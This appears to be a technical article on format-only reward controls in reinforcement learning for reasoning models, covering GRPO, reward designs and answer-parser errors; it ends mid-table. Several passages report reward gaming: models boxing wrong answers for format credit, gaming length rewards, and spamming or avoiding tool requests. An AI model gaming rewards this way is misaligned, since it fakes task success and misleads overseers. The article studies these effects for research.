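# Format-only reward controls in reinforcement learning for reasoning models

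## What a format-only reward is and what it tests

A format-only reward is a training signal for language models that depends on how a response presents its answer, not on whether the answer is right. Researchers use it as a control in reinforcement learning for reasoning. They train one copy of a model with a reward for correct answers and another with a format-only reward, then compare how much each copy's test score rises. The control is useful because programs that grade math tests look for the answer in a particular place, usually inside the typesetting command `\boxed{}`, and may mark a correct answer wrong if it appears elsewhere.

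Suppose a shop sells pencils at three for two dollars, and a model is asked how many fourteen dollars will buy. Before training, the model reasons that fourteen dollars is seven times two dollars and ends with "So you can buy 21 pencils." After training, it does the same arithmetic but ends with `\boxed{21}`. The answer parser, the program that finds the final answer in a response, checks only inside boxes. Both responses contain the right answer, but the first scores 0 because it has no box, and the second scores 1.

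This kind of parser is strict, meaning it accepts an answer only in the required format. A lenient parser also accepts answers stated elsewhere, and would have given 1 both times. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) includes a real example, in which Qwen2.5-7B answered a science question in a plain sentence and the version trained with reinforcement learning gave the same answer in a box.

### Models, rewards and scores

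Developers first train a language model to continue text from a very large collection of documents. The resulting model can often solve a mathematics problem, but that training does not require it to put its final answer in a box. The base model is the model before the reinforcement learning under study. In some experiments it is already instruction-tuned, meaning trained to follow requests, and may have less formatting left to learn. The room for improvement in formatting can be large. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, found a box in only 60% of responses from the base model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one standard test.

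Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains the base model on problems whose answers a program can check. During training, the model produces rollouts, each a complete response with reasoning and a final answer. The program extracts the final answer and compares it with a reference answer. A ground-truth reward is 1 if the two match and 0 if they do not. Training makes rollouts like the rewarded ones more likely, without showing the model worked solutions.

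A benchmark score is the percentage of a fixed set of test problems that the grader marks right. The most common set in this literature is MATH-500, which has 500 problems from a larger collection of high-school competition mathematics. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) provides 30 harder problems each year. One problem is worth 0.2 percentage points on MATH-500 and more than 3 on AIME, so small differences on AIME mean little. A gain is the trained model's score minus the base model's. A problem counts only if the response contains the right answer and the parser finds it, so a score can rise because the model gets more answers right or because the parser finds more of the right answers.

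Most of the experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each training problem, the model produces a group of rollouts; *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used sixteen. GRPO computes each rollout's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the rollout's reward and dividing by the spread of rewards within the group. The advantage is positive for rollouts that scored above the average and negative for those that scored below it. The update then raises the probability of all the tokens (word fragments) in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for those in rollouts with a negative one. A rule called clipping limits how much a single update can gain from changing these probabilities. Only reward differences within the group matter. If every rollout earns the same reward, standard implementations set all the advantages in that group to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains.

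### Two readings of a gain

Suppose RLVR raises a model's MATH-500 score from 50 to 75. The model may be solving more problems, or it may be solving the same problems and writing more of its answers in a form the parser can extract. Both can happen in one run, and we can't tell from the score alone how much each contributed.

With a strict parser that only accepts boxed answers, ground-truth training reinforces both boxing and correctness. Suppose a problem has eight rollouts, four with a box and four without, and half of each four are right. The ground-truth reward goes only to the two rollouts that are both boxed and right. The two that state the right answer in a sentence earn 0, like the wrong ones. A format-only reward goes to all four boxed rollouts, right or wrong. Since boxed and unboxed rollouts are right equally often in this group, that reward carries no information about which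 answers are correct.

The control trains the same base model twice, once with a format-only reward and once with a ground-truth reward, using the same problems, algorithm and final test. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares several rewards this way, keeping all other details constant. If the format-only run gains as much as the ground-truth run, that gain did not require knowing which answers were right. This does not prove that the ground-truth run learned only format, because two runs can reach the same score by solving different problems. If the format-only run falls well behind, the gap may reflect real improvement in the answers.

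The difference in score between a ground-truth run and a format-only run may partly reflect format, because the format-only run may not have finished learning it. Format compliance, the share of responses that pass the format check, therefore has to be measured in both runs. When Wang and colleagues trained on about 1,200 problems, 100% of the ground-truth run's MATH-500 responses contained a box, compared with 94% of the format-only run's, so format could still account for some of the difference between their scores.

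The same comparison can test rewards other than ground truth. In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) rewarded models for being confident in their own responses, without using reference answers, and had to rule out that this merely taught the models to use the box. Their reward beat a format-only reward in 25 of 30 pairings of model and benchmark. They also note that a tie between the two rewards is uninformative on a very easy benchmark, where format may be all that a model lacks, and on one far beyond the model's abilities, where no reward will help much.

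Studies define "format" slightly differently. Shao and colleagues reward any response with at least one non-empty box. Wang and colleagues reward any response from which the grading program can extract a final answer. Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, also use SymPy, a program for symbolic mathematics, to check that the output is valid mathematics. A stricter check is harder for the model to satisfy, so two format-only runs with different checks are not strictly the same control.

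Changing the reward also changes which problems the model learns from. With a format-only reward, the model can learn from a problem that it always solves but whose answer it boxes only half the time. Once it boxes the answer in every rollout, it can learn nothing more from that problem, whereas with a ground-truth reward it keeps learning from any problem it sometimes gets wrong. A format-only run can therefore run out of training signal early, even if the model still has mathematics to learn.

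### Other control rewards

A format-only reward removes correctness and keeps format. Other controls remove different things:

- A random reward, such as a coin flip for each rollout, removes every link between the reward and what the model wrote, format included.
- A constant reward, the same for every rollout, removes the reward signal altogether.
- A length-only reward removes both correctness and format and leaves only the number of tokens.
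- A shuffled-reference reward keeps the real reference answers but assigns them to the wrong problems, which removes the connection between a problem and its answer while still requiring an answer that the parser can find.

Of these, the random reward makes a format-only run hardest to interpret. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Shao and colleagues measured a MATH-500 gain of 21.4 points with random rewards and 13.8 with format-only rewards. Random rewards carry no information about format, so a format-only gain on the same model need not come from format. The survey *Checking the Checkers* (2026) treats the cause of the random-reward gain as an open question and lists three competing explanations: clipping that amplifies habits the model already has, test problems that leaked into its earlier training, and the general strength of the base model.

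Format may contribute even to gains from random rewards. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took a partly trained version of the open model OLMo-2 and trained it further with random rewards on questions made of random tokens. When they kept the surrounding instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. With random tokens alone, accuracy never rose above 23%. The instruction also specified how to write the final answer, so the difference could be due to the mention of mathematics, the format directions, or both.

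Random rewards are now a common check on new training methods. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trains software-engineering agents with an added reward based on rankings of their behaviour. Replacing this reward with random numbers in the same range gave 30.9% average accuracy, compared with 31.0% with no added reward and 33.2% with the best version of the method. *Prism-GRPO* (2026), which trains models that control robots, also replaces its quality score with random scores, while keeping the reward scale, group filtering and advantage calculation fixed. Both designs change the information in the reward and as little else as possible, which is also the aim of a format-only control.

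Many training set-ups include other terms besides the reward, and in these a constant-reward run shows how much of a gain needs no reward. Shao and colleagues confirmed that a constant reward of zero leaves the model unchanged, as expected when all advantages are zero. But when Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B for 20 steps using only a term that encourages varied output, its MATH-500 score rose from 36.0% to 63.4%. They suspect that this gain also came from format repair.

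Length needs its own control because models game rewards that favour longer responses, as *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) found. Xin and colleagues designed a length reward that peaks at half the maximum length, but a response could earn a positive total only if its format was right, so their reward combines format and length.

Shuffled references are often impractical in RLVR because a rollout will seldom match the answer to another problem. Most groups then receive all-zero rewards and provide no training signal, except where there are few possible answers, as in multiple choice. The closest example comes from a different kind of training, in which *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) gave agents an extra text-prediction task alongside their rewards. The agents reached 76.0% with shuffled targets and 69.3% with the true ones, so the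 content of the targets contributed nothing positive.

Rewards for wrong answers belong in a separate class from format-only rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) includes an inverted reward, which gives 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. This reward still contains full information about correctness, with the sign reversed.

### How the control developed

DeepSeek-R1 made rule-based rewards widely known in January 2025. DeepSeek-AI trained the first-stage model on the sum of two equally weighted rewards, one for accuracy and one for putting the reasoning between specified tags, so readers cannot tell from the accuracy curve what effect either reward had alone.

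Format-only comparisons followed within months. In April 2025, Wang and colleagues reported that training on a single problem had more than doubled a model's MATH-500 score. This was odd enough to raise the suspicion that the model was only learning to put its answers in a box. Their format-only runs recovered much of the gain, but clearly not all of it. In May, Xin and colleagues found that a format-only run kept pace with a ground-truth run for about 15 training steps and then stalled.

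Shao and colleagues released their study at the end of the same month. Nathan Lambert, a co-author, wrote in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that much small-scale open work on RLVR was "to some extent about formatting". His post gave early figures of a 19.8-point gain from format-only rewards and a 15.8-point gain from random rewards. The June version of the paper reverses that order, which is a reason not to rely on the ranking. That version also called format rewards "weak" and reserved "spurious" for random and incorrect rewards, while *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) calls all three "spurious".

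Studies in 2026 began to measure format effects without a separate format-only run, by scoring the same outputs in more than one way. Lyu describes two such studies, by Du and colleagues and by Chang and colleagues, that used their own training runs. In both, strict scores rose more than lenient ones. Lyu made the same comparison on models that others had released. For one pair of models, the gain was 30.6 points with a parser that accepted only boxed answers and 9.8 points with a more lenient one.

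### The assumption behind the control

The format-only gain measures the contribution of format only if format training changes where the model writes its answer but leaves its reasoning, including its mistakes, the same.

A format-only reward can change more than format. GRPO raises the probability of everything in a rewarded rollout, including the solution method, length and style. If rollouts with boxed answers differ from those without in other ways, the model learns those differences too. Wang and colleagues observed that up to 40% of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's MATH-500 responses ended in repetition, which can prevent a final answer from appearing. Rewarding boxed answers also discourages this repetition, so the model may finish solutions it would otherwise have left incomplete. Whether this counts as an improvement in format or in problem-solving is partly a matter of definition.

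Other changes are harder to describe as format. In *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025), a model trained with a format reward on top of an answer reward put Python code in nearly all its responses, up from 35.1% in the base model. Its responses stayed about as long as before, whereas they quickly became shorter with the answer reward alone. The two versions reached similar accuracy, so the way a model writes can change a lot with little effect on its score.

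The control overestimates how much of the gain comes from format if format training also improves the reasoning, and underestimates it if the training damages the reasoning. The results of format-only training, and later experiments that directly alter the answer marker, test the assumption that format training leaves the reasoning unchanged.

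## Format rewards in DeepSeek-R1-style training

A format-only control is often a combined reward for correctness and format with the correctness part removed. DeepSeek-AI designed the best-known combined reward for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first-stage model in *DeepSeek-R1*.

DeepSeek-AI prompted DeepSeek-R1-Zero to put its reasoning between thinking tags, then its answer between answer tags. For math problems, the final answer must also appear in a specified form, such as a box. The prompt gives no advice on how to solve the problem, because DeepSeek-AI wanted to see which methods the model would develop by itself.

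Each rollout's reward is the sum of an accuracy reward and a format reward, weighted equally. The accuracy reward depends on whether the final answer is right or, for programming problems, whether the code passes a set of tests. The format reward depends on whether the reasoning is between the thinking tags. DeepSeek-AI added the format reward to make the reasoning easy to separate from the answer and study, not to raise the score.

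The box is therefore part of the accuracy reward, not the format reward. Suppose each reward is 0 or 1 and the parser accepts only boxed answers. A response with thinking tags and the right answer in a box scores 2. A response scores 1 if it has the tags and a wrong answer, the tags and the right answer outside a box, or the right answer in a box but no tags. The paper's introduction describes the reward as "solely based on the correctness of final predictions", which leaves out both the tags and the box.

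Removing the accuracy reward from the DeepSeek reward leaves only a reward for thinking tags. A model could learn to use the tags every time but never put its answer in a box, and a parser that accepts only boxed answers would still give it 0. A control for benchmark gains therefore has to reward the answer format that the benchmark's parser needs. Shao and colleagues did this by rewarding a non-empty box, and Wang and colleagues by rewarding any answer that the grading program could extract.

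DeepSeek-AI kept a format reward when they trained DeepSeek-R1. For general requests, such as writing tasks, no program can check the answer, so they added the format reward to a score from a reward model, a separate model trained to predict human preferences. They also rewarded the proportion of words in the intended language, because DeepSeek-R1-Zero often mixed English and Chinese. This language reward slightly lowered performance in their tests, but they kept it because it made the reasoning more readable.

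### How training code checks format

Open-R1, Hugging Face's open reproduction of DeepSeek-R1, includes a strict format check. The whole response has to match one pattern: an opening thinking tag, some text, a closing thinking tag, and then the same for the answer tags, with nothing before or after. A match earns 1 and anything else earns 0. A model that has never used the tags may fail this check in every rollout, and then no rollout earns more than another. Open-R1 therefore also offers a check that gives partial credit, a quarter of a point for each of the four tags that appears exactly once. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PrAg-PO*, used the same kind of count:

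```
function tag_reward(response):
    score = 0
    for tag in [think_open, think_close, answer_open, answer_close]:
        if count(tag, response) == 1:
            score = score + 0.25
    return score
```

The count ignores the order of the tags and the text between them, so a response containing only the four tags would receive the full reward. Lu and colleagues found that they did not need to check the order because the models learned it anyway. When a prompt already ended with the opening thinking tag, they counted only the three remaining tags, at a third of a point each. For prompts that asked for a fixed phrase, such as "The final answer is:", they gave a reward of 1 if the phrase appeared exactly once.

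A check for a non-empty box needs slightly more code, because answers often contain braces of their own:

```
function box_reward(response):
    start = position after the last "\boxed{" in response
    if start does not exist: return 0
    end = position of the brace that closes this box
    if end does not exist: return 0
    if the text from start to end is blank: return 0
    return 1
```

To find the closing brace, the program adds one to a counter at each opening brace and subtracts one at each closing brace. Without this count, it would cut `\boxed{\frac{1}{2}}` off after the first 1. The program does not compare the contents with anything, so a box containing the word "banana" receives a reward of 1.

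Small differences in the format-checking code change what the model has to learn. One box check that Lu and colleagues print doesn't test for blank contents, so an empty box would pass. The extractor in Verma's *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), a book about training runs on one or a few processors, returns an answer only if the response has exactly one non-empty box. A response that boxes an intermediate result and then the final answer would pass Lu and colleagues' check but fail Verma's.

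Other projects check less of the format or penalise errors more. TRL, Hugging Face's general library for this kind of training, includes a check that looks for the thinking tags and ignores how the answer is written. *Logic-RL* (Xie et al., 2025), which trained models on logic puzzles, gave 1 point for good format and subtracted 1 for bad format. It then added 2 points for a right answer, or subtracted 1.5 for a wrong one and 2 for one the program could not extract.

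### What each design rewards

A training pipeline can combine format and correctness in several ways. The table below gives the reward for each kind of response, where "good format" means the answer is in a box. The first and third designs need a lenient parser for correctness, because they give some credit for a right answer outside a box.

| Design | Right, good format | Right, bad format | Wrong, good format | Wrong, bad format |
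|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format added to correctness | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Format as a gate on correctness | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Format bonus for right answers only | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| No format term, box-only parser | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Format-only control | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

When a pipeline adds the accuracy and format rewards with equal weight, a right answer in bad format gets the same reward as a wrong answer in good format. The model gains as much reward from learning to put its answer in the box as from learning to solve the problem, and using the box is usually easier to learn.

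A gate multiplies the accuracy and format rewards instead of adding them, so a response earns nothing unless it is both correct and well formatted. A pipeline with no format term gives the same rewards if its parser accepts only boxed answers. Dropping the format term therefore removes the reward for format only if the parser also accepts answers outside the box.

The table also shows how to turn each pipeline into a format-only control. If the pipeline adds a format reward to the correctness reward, the experimenter deletes the correctness term. If it uses format as a gate, the experimenter removes the correctness factor from the product. If it has no format term, the experimenter has to skip the comparison with the reference answer and give a reward of 1 whenever the parser finds any answer. In all three cases, right and wrong answers in good format then earn the same reward. If the original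 pipeline gave nothing for right answers in bad format, the change removes no other information about correctness.

That condition fails for an added reward with a lenient parser. The change from the first row of the table to the last also removes the credit for right answers outside the box. If the format-only run then scores lower, the cause may be either the missing information about correctness or the stricter treatment of format. A box-only pipeline avoids this problem, so it is the cleaner starting point for the control.

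*Logic-RL* adds a format reward to an answer reward, but checks the answer only if the response passes the format check. A right answer in good format scores 3, a wrong answer in good format scores −0.5, and any response in bad format scores −3. A well-formatted wrong answer therefore scores 2.5 points higher than a badly formatted right one.

### When an added format reward affects training

GRPO compares each rollout only with the others for the same problem, so an added format reward affects the update in some groups and cancels out in others. If a group has four rollouts, one of each kind in the table, and the pipeline adds the two rewards, the rollouts earn 2, 1, 1 and 0. Subtracting the mean of 1 and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. The update raises the probability of the right answer in good format, lowers that of the wrong answer in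 bad format, and has no direct effect on the other two.

With a gate, the same rollouts earn 1, 0, 0 and 0. The advantage is about 1.7 for the right answer in good format and −0.6 for each of the others, so the update discourages the right answer in bad format as much as the two wrong answers. If format earns a bonus only when the answer is right, the right answer in bad format has an advantage of about 0.3, and each wrong answer has about −0.9. Of the three designs, only this one encourages every right answer in this group.

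Once every rollout in a group passes the format check, an added format reward raises all their rewards equally. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so the format reward cancels out and only correctness matters. Lu and colleagues relied on this when they gave a constant format reward of 1 for prompts with no format requirement. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps. If it learned the tags early, as models usually do, the format reward had almost no direct effect for most of that time.

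When every rollout in a group is wrong, the rewards differ only in format, and the group gives the same training signal as a format-only control. This is common on hard problems. For example, a model that solves a problem 5% of the time will get every rollout wrong in about 44% of groups of sixteen. Training on a combined accuracy and format reward therefore includes some format-only training, and the amount depends on how hard the problems are for the model.

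Giving format a smaller weight does not weaken its effect in groups where only format varies. Suppose all eight rollouts are wrong, half pass the format check, and a pass earns 0.1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.05, so the advantages are 1 and −1, the same as if a pass earned a full point. The weight matters only in groups where both format and correctness vary, or in versions of GRPO that do not divide by the standard deviation, such as Dr. GRPO.

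### Removing the format reward

Several teams have trained reasoning models without an explicit format reward. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave a reward of 1 for a matching answer and 0 otherwise, and found that a base model quickly learned the required format from this reward alone. The table predicts this for a parser that accepts answers in only one place, as long as the model sometimes puts a right answer there. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that strict format rewards could do harm. Some of its base models followed instructions poorly, and penalising a missing box discouraged these models from exploring different ways of solving a problem.

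Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TPRU*, removed the format reward and kept the rest of the pipeline the same. They trained the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B to understand sequences of images, with tasks such as putting photographs of a LEGO assembly in order. The prompt asked for thinking and answer tags and included worked examples. The table shows accuracy on their own test and on two public benchmarks.

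| Test | Before training | Trained without format reward | Trained with format reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPRU-Test | 50.33% | 74.40% | 75.70% |
| MuirBench | 58.35% | 63.96% | 65.04% |
| LEGO-Puzzles | 36.5% | 41.64% | 42.82% |

The run without a format reward kept about 95% of the gain on TPRU-Test, 84% on MuirBench and 81% on LEGO-Puzzles. TPRU-Test has 461 questions, so the 1.3-point difference there amounts to six questions. Two training runs that differ only in their random seed could easily be that far apart. Verma estimates that, when scores vary by about 5 points from run to run, establishing a 2-point difference takes about 99 runs of each version. However, the run with a format reward scored higher in every comparison, and the differences were largest on the ordering questions in the two public benchmarks, at 4 to 5 points.

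The experiment by Gao and colleagues shows that the model did not need a separate format reward, but it does not establish their conclusion that most of the improvement came from better reasoning about time and not from imitating the output format. The accuracy reward may have taught the format too, if it required an answer in the answer tags. To measure how much of the gain came from format, they would have needed to remove the accuracy reward and keep the format reward. Removing the format reward could have little effect even if training on format alone had a large one.

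Removing the format reward hurt performance more in *PrAg-PO*. To make the model's solutions more varied, Lu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with thirteen prompts, some asking for thinking tags, some for a separate section that checks the work, and some for no particular structure. Without format rewards, the model mostly did not follow these instructions and wrote every solution in the same free-form style. Its accuracy was consistently lower, and training collapsed after about 1,500 steps. With format rewards, the model was still improving after more than 2,000 steps and reached 80.4% on MATH-500, compared with 75.4% for ordinary GRPO with a single prompt.

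The format rewards helped by making the model follow the different prompts, which kept its solutions varied. This result does not come from the parser finding more answers, because the accuracy reward required a box in both versions. Most pipelines use the same prompt for every problem, so a format reward cannot add variety this way.

### When good format is the safe choice

He, Qu and colleagues (2025) dropped the format reward in *FrameThinker* because it changed how their model behaved. The model answers questions about long videos. It first looks at a few frames and can then request more, such as those between two points in the video, before answering. Each request must follow an exact format. When the team included a format reward about as large as the accuracy reward, the model soon made almost no requests.

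Their explanation is that answering directly, even with a guess, was a safe way to earn the format reward. Requesting frames could lead to a better answer, but one badly written request meant a reward of 0. As a hypothetical example, suppose a direct guess is right 30% of the time and always passes the format check. Requesting frames raises accuracy to 50%, but 20% of attempts contain a format error and earn nothing.

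| Reward | Direct guess | Requesting frames |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Accuracy plus format | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Accuracy plus a format bonus for right answers only | 0.6 | 0.8 |

When only accuracy is rewarded, requesting frames earns more on average. Adding 1 point for good format makes guessing the better choice, because guessing carries no risk of losing that point. Giving the format bonus only for right answers makes requesting frames the better choice again. A format reward can cause this problem if it is safer to earn with a worse method, even if it is no easier to earn than the accuracy reward.

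He and colleagues dropped the format reward, but an implicit one remained, because a badly written request causes an error that ends the attempt before the model can earn the accuracy reward. The model was also trained on 2,392 worked examples before reinforcement learning began, so it could already write requests. Their comparison of the two versions shows the number of requests over time, so it supports the claim about the model's behaviour better than any claim about accuracy.

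This problem is less likely in single-turn mathematics, because writing a box at the end of a solution takes only a few tokens and does not limit how the model reasons. A format rule can still restrict the reasoning if it covers more than the final answer. Lu and colleagues tried giving a format reward only if the response ended within about 70 characters of its last box, to stop the model from writing gibberish after its answer. Training collapsed early and accuracy fell substantially. They do not explain how the rule caused this, but the rule withholds the format reward from a model that boxes the right answer and then adds a sentence or two of checking.

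### Adding format or making it depend on correctness

Verma argues that a pipeline should never reward format by itself. If a model cannot yet solve the problems but can easily write a box, it will learn to box wrong answers. The reward then rises while accuracy stays at zero, and someone watching only the total reward may think the model is learning to solve problems. Verma calls this one of the most common complaints in online discussions of such training. In the CRAFT experiments, a 0.5-billion-parameter model reached 99.5% format compliance and 0% exact match with the reference answers.

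Verma proposes counting format only when the answer is correct. The mathematics chapter illustrates the problem with sketched curves for format and accuracy, but the measured evidence comes from a different task, in which a 4-billion-parameter model answered questions by searching for information. Verma's first reward summed five terms: one for a correct answer, one for basing the answer on the search results, and penalties for too many searches, repeated searches and badly written search commands. The total reward stayed around 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%, because the model had improved on the easier terms at the expense of correctness.

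The version that worked used this formula, where F1 measures the overlap between the model's answer and the reference on a scale from 0 to 1:

`reward = F1 + F1 × sigmoid(F1) × (sum of the other terms)`

The sigmoid rises from 0.5 at F1 = 0 to about 0.73 at F1 = 1. The other terms contribute nothing when the answer is completely wrong (F1 = 0), about 31% of their full value when F1 is 0.5, and about 73% when the answer is fully correct (F1 = 1). A model therefore can no longer make up for a wrong answer by searching neatly.

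Lu and colleagues seem to recommend the opposite. They report that "simple additive format rewards often achieve the best performance" and that more complicated conditions can reduce accuracy. But the two recommendations are partly about different things. The complicated conditions they warn against are inside the format check, such as long patterns or the limit on text after the box. Their "additive" rewards are ones like the tag count, which adds a quarter of a point for each tag. They did add the format score to the accuracy reward, but they do not report a comparison with a gate, and Verma did not test a gate on a set-up like theirs. A simple tag count, rewarded only when the answer is right, would follow both pieces of advice.

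Differences between the tasks could explain the rest of the disagreement. Once the model uses all four tags every time, the format reward is the same for every rollout and GRPO cancels it out. Verma's search penalties continue to compete with correctness throughout training, because the model can nearly always reduce them by skipping another search or rewording another query.

The models also differ in starting ability. In Lu and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B already scored 61.8% on MATH-500 before training, so most groups would have contained some right answers and the accuracy reward had an effect from the start. With a weaker model or harder problems, more groups contain only wrong answers, and in those groups the model can learn only from an added format reward. Verma's warning applies mainly to that situation.

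A gate has the opposite weakness. If all the answers in a group are wrong, every rollout earns 0 whatever its format, and the model learns nothing from that group. A model that rarely boxes its answers and rarely gets them right may almost never earn a reward. If it boxes 10% of its answers and gets 5% right, and the two are unrelated, only 1 rollout in 200 earns one. An added format reward would let it learn from most groups. Verma avoids this problem by first training the model on worked examples in the right format, as the FrameThinker team also did. A gate has little downside once a model has learned the format this way.

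Making a reward depend on correctness does not prevent every exploit. He and colleagues first rewarded their model for requesting video frames whether or not its final answer was right. The model began to repeat the same request, and its reasoning turned into meaningless text. Giving the reward only for right answers stopped this, but the model still made requests that did not match its reasoning, such as requesting frames from a different part of the video than the one its reasoning had selected. The team had to add a separate program to detect these mismatches and set the reward to 0. When they rewarded the number of turns instead, training collapsed even when only right answers earned the reward.

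## How an answer parser turns a response into a score

Scoring a response, in training and on the final test, takes four steps: finding the final answer, extracting it from the surrounding text, normalising it (rewriting it in a standard notation) and comparing it with the answer key. The answer parser handles the first two. Many projects put all four in one program, which they call a checker or verifier.

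Suppose the key is 0.5 and the response ends with "so the probability is `\boxed{\dfrac{1}{2}}`". The program finds the last box and copies its contents, `\dfrac{1}{2}`. It replaces `\dfrac`, a command for a larger fraction, with the ordinary `\frac`, and converts the fraction to 0.5. This equals the key, so the response scores 1.

Each step can go wrong:

- **Finding the answer.** The response may have no box, or several. Reading the last box works if the model boxes an intermediate result and then the final answer, but not if it boxes the final answer and then a check. A response that reaches the token limit, the maximum length the experimenter allows, may stop before it gives any answer.
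- **Cutting it out.** A program that takes the last unbroken run of digits reads "1,800" as 800 and "3.5" as 5.
- **Normalising it.** Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained models to reason in Greek, which uses a point to separate thousands and a comma for decimals. Their program assumed the English convention. It read 114.200, meaning 114,200, as 114.2, and would have read 3,5 as 35.
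- **Comparing it.** A program that compares only text rejects "1/2" when the key is "0.5". Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, show a checker rejecting 45° because the key gave the same angle as π/4.

The Greek number error changed only 5 of 1,100 mathematics scores, less than half a percentage point. But all five were right answers written in correct Greek notation, and no English test would have revealed the problem. Kirouane and Petrocheilos noticed it only when they reread the code to see whether it could serve as a training reward.

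*xVerify* (2025) expresses the last two steps as one rule, in which Φ stands for normalisation:

`score = 1 if Φ(extracted answer) = Φ(reference answer), otherwise 0`

Two equal answers therefore count as different whenever Φ leaves them in different forms.

A score of 0 doesn't show whether the answer was wrong or which step failed. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026), a comparison of small models, labels each response as correct, a wrong answer, an extraction failure (the program found no usable answer in the model's output), or a hard failure, such as a crash or timeout. Both kinds of failure count as incorrect in the accuracy figure, but readers can still see how many there were.

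### False negatives and false positives

A false negative is a correct answer that the program scores as 0. A false positive is a response that scores 1 although its final answer is wrong or missing. Strict parsers tend to produce false negatives. Lenient parsers avoid many of these but may accept numbers that were not given as the final answer.

The table shows four common parsers applied to the earlier pencil problem, whose answer is 21. The any-match parser accepts a response if the reference answer appears anywhere in it.

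| Response | Is it right? | Last box | Answer tag | Last number | Any match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You can buy 21 pencils for 14 dollars." | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "The answer is `\boxed{21}`. Check: 21 ÷ 3 = 7." | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 21 between answer tags, with nothing after it | Yes | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "7 × 3 = 21, and 21 ÷ 3 = 7, so `\boxed{7}`." | No | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Stops at the token limit after "7 × 3 = 21" | No final answer | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

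The any-match parser accepts all three right answers, but also the other two responses. The last-number parser fails when the model writes another number after its answer. It can also give credit to an unfinished response that happens to stop at the right number.

Many programs try several of these methods in turn. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) looks first for the benchmark's own answer marker, then a box, then the phrase "the answer is", and then the last number. For the harder MATH problems, it reads only the last box. A model that never uses boxes could therefore score well on GSM8K and get nothing on MATH, even if it solved both sets equally well. In one experiment, the paper adds "Final answer:" and an opening box to the prompt, so the model only has to fill in the box.

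### What Math-Verify adds

Many training projects use Math-Verify, a checker from Hugging Face. As *When2Think* (2026) describes it, Math-Verify uses a ranked list of rules to find an answer written in plain text or LaTeX, the typesetting language used for mathematics. It converts the answer into a symbolic expression, then tests whether the expression is algebraically equal to the reference answer or numerically equal within a small tolerance. A checker like this can accept 1/2, 2/4 and 0.5 for the same reference answer.

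Math-Verify is therefore lenient about both where the answer appears and how the model writes it. Replacing a box-only parser with Math-Verify also reduces the model's incentive to learn to box its answers.

A numerical tolerance that is too loose could accept 0.33 for 1/3. Math-Verify also misses some equivalent answers. *When2Think* runs it alongside a second checker, MARIO Eval, which has separate rules for different types of answer.

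### An audit of three parsers

One researcher measured the errors of three simple parsers on 500 GSM8K responses from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model. The prompt asked for the final answer between answer tags. A second language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read each response and identified the answer that the model had settled on. On 50 responses that the researcher also labelled by hand, the two agreed 48 times, and the researcher attributed both disagreements to errors in the hand labels.

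The judge marked 140 of the 500 responses correct. The audit's "lenient" parser is the any-match parser from the previous table, and its "strict tag" parser reads only the answer tag.

| Parser | Right answers accepted | Other responses accepted | Precision | Recall | F1 | Resulting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last number | 128 of 140 | 5 of 360 | 96.2% | 91.4% | 0.938 | 26.6% |
| Lenient | 135 of 140 | 57 of 360 | 70.3% | 96.4% | 0.813 | 38.4% |
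| Strict tag | 44 of 140 | 2 of 360 | 95.7% | 31.4% | 0.473 | 9.2% |

Precision is the share of accepted responses that are correct, so false positives lower it. Recall is the share of correct responses that the parser accepts, so false negatives lower it. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and is high only if both are high.

The strict tag parser was rarely wrong when it accepted an answer, but it missed 96 correct ones, mostly because the model left out the tags. The lenient parser missed only five, but it accepted 57 responses with wrong final answers because the reference number appeared somewhere in the working. This is most likely when the reference answer is a small number. The last-number parser made fewer errors in total than either of the others. When it failed, it usually took the wrong number from a closing sentence, such as the 7 when the sentence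 said that someone pays a certain amount every 7 days.

A benchmark would report only the last column. The same 500 responses score 9%, 27% or 38% depending on the parser, compared with the judge's figure of 28%. The last-number parser comes closest partly because its few false positives offset some of its false negatives. The ranking also depends on how the model formats its answers. If the model had learned to use the tags every time, the strict tag parser might have been the most accurate of the three.

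The researcher then used each parser as the accuracy reward in a separate GRPO run on 100 training problems. Each resulting model answered 50 test problems, always choosing its most probable next token, and the judge scored the answers.

| Parser used for the reward | Accuracy by the judge | Last-number accuracy with random sampling |
|---|---|---|
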